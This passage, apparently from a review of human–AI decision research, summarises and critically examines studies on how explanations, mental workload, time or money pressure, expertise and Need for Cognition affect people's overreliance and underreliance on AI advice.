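In the exam experiment, people with two-sided explanations accepted 67.7% of right answers, fewer than people with one-sided explanations (74.0%) but more than people who saw only the answer (60.4%). The loss was clearest among people who said they already knew the solution, who judged 61.5% of the answers correctly with a two-sided explanation and 80.0% with the answer alone. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, but it probably rests on few judgments, since the researchers had chosen problems that most participants couldn't solve.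 People who thought they might solve a problem given time judged answers most accurately with two-sided explanations (64.0%, against 47.4% with the answer alone).

An AI that always argues against the person can cause a similar loss. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, probably because it made people doubt correct judgments that matched the AI's prediction.

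More selective challenges may avoid this tradeoff. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) reports that discussing specific disagreements with an AI reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. People in the comparison group also decided before seeing the AI's advice, so cognitive forcing alone can't explain the benefit. *Does More Advice Help?* found a similar result when people could ask for a second opinion. People may have asked more often when the AI was wrong, and so done the extra reading mostly when it was useful. But the benefit appeared only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often, and therefore seldom led people to reject its correct answers.

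## Studies that measure or vary difficulty and mental load

The maze researchers made their task harder by lengthening the search for an answer. But many real decisions are hard because more than one answer looks plausible. Researchers have studied such decisions by measuring how demanding each one is for a person, or by adding pressure with time limits and money. On these tasks, explanations have mostly failed to help where people needed the most help.

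### Brain recordings and noisy images

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, recorded the brain activity of 34 people as they identified objects such as boats and dogs in noisy images. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each person saw 240 images, some much noisier than others, and had six seconds to choose one of four labels for each. The image then reappeared with the AI's label, and the person had six more seconds to keep or change their answer. For half of the images, the second view included a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the AI. The AI was right 80% of the time.

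When people work harder mentally, theta brain waves tend to get stronger at the front of the head and alpha waves tend to get weaker farther back. The researchers divided theta by alpha to get an index of mental workload. A program then sorted each person's images into low- and high-workload groups. The recordings came from the first six seconds, before the AI's label appeared, so they measure how demanding the image was but not whether the heatmap added to the load.

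This sorting matched an earlier classification of the images as easy or hard 79% of the time. The researchers attribute the mismatches to people finding different images hard. Some could also come from errors in the recordings.

To measure reliance, they adapted two ratios from earlier work:

> relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ (right first answers kept + switches to a wrong AI answer)

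> relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer ÷ (switches to a right AI answer + wrong first answers kept when the AI was right)

High relative self-reliance means little overreliance, and high relative AI reliance means little underreliance. Suppose someone starts with the right answer on 10 images that the AI gets wrong, then keeps it on 7 and switches on 3. Her relative self-reliance is 70%. On 20 other images, the AI is right and she starts out wrong. If she switches on 12 of them, her relative AI reliance is 60%. This table shows how the researchers counted each case:

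| First answer | AI answer | Final answer | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to AI's | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Switches to AI's | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Keeps own | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to AI's | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own | Underreliance |
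| Same as AI's | Right or wrong | Any | Not counted |

Overreliance was much higher on the high-workload images. The odds of relative self-reliance were about a tenth of those on low-workload images (interval for the ratio 0.03 to 0.21). Someone who scored 90% on this measure for low-workload images would score about 48% for high-workload ones. Relative AI reliance did not clearly change. It would have risen too if people had simply deferred to the AI on hard images, so they instead became worse at judging when to switch.

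Part of the fall in relative self-reliance may come from the formula. If a person's first answer is wrong and differs from the AI's wrong answer, switching to the AI's answer lowers the ratio, but keeping the first answer doesn't raise it. People start with more wrong answers on hard images. Suppose someone switches to the AI's wrong answer half the time, regardless of difficulty. If she first gets eight out of eight easy images right, she keeps four of those answers and scores 50%. If she first gets four out of eight hard images right, she keeps two of those right answers but switches four times in all, so she scores 33%. The odds fall by half in this example and by nine-tenths in the experiment, so the formula probably explains only part of the change.

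People with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on low-workload images, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload images. They did worse than the AI on those images even though everyone decided before seeing its answer, a form of cognitive forcing that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment.

Heatmaps had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy at either level of workload. They may still have improved accuracy modestly on high-workload images, where the estimated odds of a correct final answer were 1.14 times as high with heatmaps (interval 0.97 to 1.36). The reliance results are less certain because the researchers printed identical figures for the effect of heatmaps on both reliance ratios, probably by mistake.

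### When several answers look plausible

Members of the same group found a similar problem with text. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist, in a study titled *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Everyone saw an AI suggestion, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the suggestion.

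The researchers measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular profession, then:

> difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The 0.2 is there because the most popular of five options must get at least a fifth of the choices. Difficulty is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.5 when 60% choose the same profession, and 1 when people split evenly across all five. A biography would count as easy even if nearly everyone chose the same wrong profession.

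The experiment used 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66. Highlights reduced overreliance on the easy ones, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared on the hardest. The benefit reached zero at a difficulty of about 0.5, by a rough calculation from the published estimates. This is the opposite of the maze results, in which highlights helped most clearly on the hardest mazes.

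For example, an AI might label a surgeon as a teacher because her biography mentions training young doctors. A reader who can tell she is a surgeon will see from a highlight on "training" what misled the AI. But if another biography describes someone who studies memory at a university, a highlight on "university" makes "professor" look reasonable and gives the reader no way to rule out "psychologist".

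The evidence that highlights helped on easy biographies is tentative, because the change in their effect with difficulty was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). Compared with people who had classified the same biographies without AI, both groups were misled by wrong AI suggestions at every level of difficulty. Highlights did not significantly change the size of this effect at any level. Each person saw only five wrong suggestions.

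Participants seemed largely unaware of these influences. In an optional survey afterward, 91 of them rated how much they had thought about the AI's wrong suggestions. Their ratings did not vary clearly with difficulty or highlights, although difficulty had strongly affected how often they accepted those suggestions.

These results probably differ from the maze results because the tasks were hard for different reasons. A path drawn through a large maze saves people a long search. A noisy image takes no longer to look at than a clear one, but it may be impossible to tell whether it shows a dog or a cat. A heatmap over the animal's head doesn't show which it is, because the AI can give the wrong label even when it uses the right part of the image. Heatmaps can help people notice an object they have overlooked, such as an aircraft hidden in the noise, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that such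 images were too rare to affect the results.

The six-second viewing time in the EEG experiment may also have mattered, but a lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason. The researchers needed a fixed interval for the recordings and had checked only that six seconds was enough to answer. Studying a heatmap as well could take longer. But the people who read biographies had no six-second limit, and highlights didn't help them with the harder biographies either.

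Both results fit the cost–benefit argument, since heatmaps and highlights probably did little to make the hard decisions easier to check. They count against the broader claim that simple explanations work best on hard tasks. Neither experiment included a longer explanation, so the results can't show whether more detail would have worked better.

### Does more detail feel harder?

Explanations that are harder to understand may still be more useful. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications, each with eleven facts about the applicant and the loan. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%. Each of the other four groups also saw a different type of explanation: similar past applications, a bar chart of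 each fact's contribution, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals.

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. For example, it might show that the AI would have approved the same applicant for a smaller loan. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than bar charts, but counterfactuals may have made them more accurate.

The evidence for this benefit is weak. Cau and Spano set a strict threshold of p = 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and the accuracy gain from counterfactuals missed it (p = 0.0149). In a later, unplanned analysis, the gain seems to have come from loans the AI got wrong. Counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision on those loans by about 2.4 and made almost no difference on the others.

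Cau and Spano interpret that analysis differently, concluding that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions but sometimes made them less accurate when the AI was correct. These conclusions can't both be true when people choose between approving and rejecting, because anyone who follows a correct prediction decides correctly.

The displays for counterfactuals and similar past applications looked almost the same. Each showed three applications and highlighted how they differed from the current one, yet the past applications had no measurable effect. If the difference in effect is real, the amount of detail can't explain it. One possible reason is that a counterfactual shows which changes would reverse the AI's decision, so a reader can notice when the decision depends on something unimportant.

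After each loan, participants rated its difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The table shows averages of the published figures for people who saw AI predictions.

| AI prediction | AI confidence | Number of loans | Prediction accepted | Rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% | 3.2 |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% | 3.8 |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% | 3.4 |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% | 3.5 |

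When the AI was confident, people relied on it more and found the decision easier, even when it was wrong. Overall, they accepted about 77% of its wrong predictions and 69% of its right ones. The study used only eight loans, so a few misleading applications could have produced this pattern. Still, the ratings show that people can find a decision fairly easy and still get it wrong, so designers shouldn't treat a low load rating as evidence that an explanation works.

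The breast cancer study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, varied the amount of detail more directly. 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnosed ultrasound images using four increasingly detailed AI displays. The first showed only the AI's diagnosis, the second added the probability of each diagnosis, the third added the suspected location of the tumor, and the fourth added areas of high and low confidence. Participants diagnosed ten images with each display, then rated their mental demand and stress on five-point scales.

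Mental demand was 0.11 points lower with the most detailed display than with the diagnosis alone, and none of the three more detailed displays changed it significantly. The most detailed display was more demanding only than the third, by 0.07 points. These results don't support the researchers' statement in their discussion that the most detailed display increased mental demand.

Stress did rise by 0.39 points with the third display (p = 0.015). But this was the only significant result among six comparisons, and the rise was smaller with the fourth display, which had more detail. All the clinicians also used the displays in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they reached the detailed versions, which could have hidden an increase in mental demand. They may also have been more tired by then, which could have raised their stress.

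*Engaging with AI* instead calculated the mental load of each display from its contents. Its 108 participants chose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs of meals, they chose alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and finally saw one of six aids. Eighteen participants saw each aid.

Relative self-reliance differs from the usual measure of overreliance because it counts only the cases where the AI was wrong and people had started with the right answer. Before any aid appeared, people ended up with the AI's choice in 74% of the decisions where it was wrong, but in most of those cases they had already made the same mistake alone. They had started with the right meal 203 times and kept it 109 times, so their relative self-reliance was 54%. When the AI was right and they had started out wrong, they switched 42% of the time.

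To calculate the load of each aid, the researchers counted what it contained and took a logarithm:

| Aid | What the researchers counted | Load score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written by the AI | Length of the questions | 1.97 |
| Labeled photographs of the meals | Labeled parts and length of the labels | 1.75 |
| Written explanation | Length of the text | 1.52 |
| Entering confidence in oneself and the AI | Inputs multiplied by confidence levels | 1.20 |
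| Confidence levels for the AI and the user | Number of confidence levels | 0.60 |
| Chart of past performance | Parts of the chart | 0.60 |

The printed formulas use base-2 logarithms, but the scores fit base 10. The written explanation's score of 1.52 corresponds to about 33 words in base 10 but fewer than three in base 2. The choice of base doesn't change the ranking. A bigger problem is that the logarithm makes long texts look only slightly more demanding than short ones. An explanation ten times as long would score 2.52, about 1.7 times as much. The score also doesn't reflect whether a reader has to consider the points together.

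The paper is inconsistent about which aids helped. According to the abstract, written explanations made people more accurate. In the results, the researchers report a significant improvement with visual explanations (p = 0.018), but a few paragraphs later they report no significant difference with them (p = 0.673). The second passage includes the load score for written explanations, so it probably refers to those. That would mean written explanations didn't help, but in the discussion the researchers again say that written explanations led to an improvement and visual ones didn't.

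The study therefore can't settle whether written explanations made people more accurate, let alone more critical.

The questions about load have problems too. The researchers averaged a rating of mental demand with a rating of how consistent the AI seemed, so a high score could mean a demanding task or a consistent AI. On another question, 1 meant "very complex" and 7 meant "very simple", but the researchers read higher scores as greater complexity. After using written explanations, people rated the help as simpler than the AI systems they normally used, but the researchers took these higher scores as a sign of possible overload.

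Confidence levels improved accuracy most clearly (p = 0.004) and were one of the two aids with the lowest load score. However, a language model had estimated the user's confidence level after receiving the correct answer to the question, so the number may have contained a hint that no real system could give.

### Pressure from outside the task

The situation in which a person decides can also add mental load. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested two kinds of pressure on 302 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get about 55% of these judgments right, little better than chance. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Some saw no explanation, some saw highlighted words, and others saw a reason written by ChatGPT. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews.

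Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. Under the ordinary rule, a correct answer earned 50 cents. Under the second, a mistake also cost 80 cents, which raised the difference between being right and wrong from 50 cents to $1.30. Under the third, people saw a timer on the screen and earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The risk of losing money made people work longer, as the cost–benefit argument predicts. They spent 40% more time on their first decision and 10% more time considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. In the maze experiment, by contrast, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Someone who keeps working on a maze will eventually find out whether the path is open, but a hotel review may contain nothing that shows whether its author stayed there.

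The written reasons gave people little to check. ChatGPT received a label and had to justify it, so it could argue for either answer. It justified labeling one review fake by saying that the review praised the hotel too much and mentioned no drawbacks. Every review in the experiment was positive, so many genuine ones probably fit much the same description.

People were less accurate under the time limit. Their average relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance also fell with either kind of explanation. Haduong and Smith attribute this to people rushing and relying on the AI, and one participant reported just going along with it on the timed reviews. But in their regression analysis, pressure predicted accuracy but neither reliance ratio, so the evidence that pressure changed reliance is weaker.

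People took about 20 seconds per review with the time limit and 30 without it. Most therefore had time left, and the timer may have harmed their decisions by making them anxious or distracting them, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people lack the working memory to use a detailed explanation. A more direct test would have people remember a string of digits while they read short or long explanations of the same wrong answers.

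Load may also affect what people learn from an AI's mistakes. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how people update their trust from one decision to the next. According to its subtitle, the study found evidence that load affects some of the ways people update trust but not others. If so, a busy person might notice that the AI was wrong and still not become more careful the next time. Trust and reliance can change separately, though, so an effect on trust wouldn't show that load makes people accept more wrong answers.

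### Expertise and Need for Cognition

People who know more about a subject should find it easier to use an explanation that only shows what influenced the AI. In their paper on biographies, Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Yin that supports this. Explanations of how much each fact contributed to the AI's prediction helped participants rely on the AI more appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in a less familiar one. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so knowledge may not fully explain the result.

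The diabetes study found no clear advantage for people who knew more. Among participants who saw written explanations, those familiar with managing diabetes chose the right meal 72.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the others. Among those who saw confidence levels, the figures were 77.9% and 71.8%. Each of these groups had only 7 to 11 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also excluded anyone with medical expertise in diabetes, so the results offer little evidence about professionals.

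In the breast cancer study, older clinicians reported less mental demand and stress, and the researchers suggest that experience made the task easier. The statistical evidence looks too strong to believe, with a p-value below one in a trillion for age and mental demand from only 28 people. The researchers may have treated several ratings by the same clinician as if they came from different people.

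Testing the expertise reversal effect would require giving short and detailed explanations to both novices and experts and comparing how many wrong AI answers they accept. The breast cancer researchers tested displays with different amounts of detail on clinicians with different amounts of experience, but they reported no analysis of whether the effect of detail depended on experience.

The findings on Need for Cognition conflict more clearly. High scorers seemed to gain more from cognitive forcing in the meal experiment, and they benefited more from explanations in the route and grammar tasks. The trait made no clear difference on hard mazes, and Cau and Spano's loan study found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.78) or rated difficulty (p = 0.47).

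Cau and Spano expected low scorers to pay more attention to the AI's prediction and confidence than to its explanation. Instead, both groups ranked the facts about the loan as most important to their decisions, the explanation second and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. These rankings were self-reported and may not match what people did.

The conflict may arise because the trait matters more when people can choose how much effort to make. Cau and Spano describe two experiments by Millecamp and colleagues on music recommendations. In the first, people had to open the explanations themselves. Explanations made low scorers more confident in the playlists they created and high scorers less confident. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and the trait had no effect on how people perceived them. But Gajos and Mamykina found that high scorers learned more from an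 explanation that was always visible, so choice can't account for every difference. People in that experiment had to work out the answer from the explanation, which may have given high scorers another chance to put in more effort.

Cau and Spano suggest that the difficulty of their task also hid differences between people. Earlier researchers had found such differences with music, meals and tutoring software. The loan decisions, however, involved eleven facts, an unfamiliar subject and a complicated explanation. If the task was too demanding for almost everyone, enjoying thinking might not have helped. This account fits the mazes less well, because highlights made even the hard ones manageable for many people.

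Cau and Spano, like Buçinca and colleagues, split participants at the median score, which may add to the confusion. Someone just above the median then counts as a high scorer, as do people who greatly enjoy difficult problems, while someone just below it counts as a low scorer. The median also depends on who takes part, so the same person could be a high scorer in one study and a low scorer in another. A designer who used the questionnaire to decide who gets a detailed explanation would have no established cutoff to follow.
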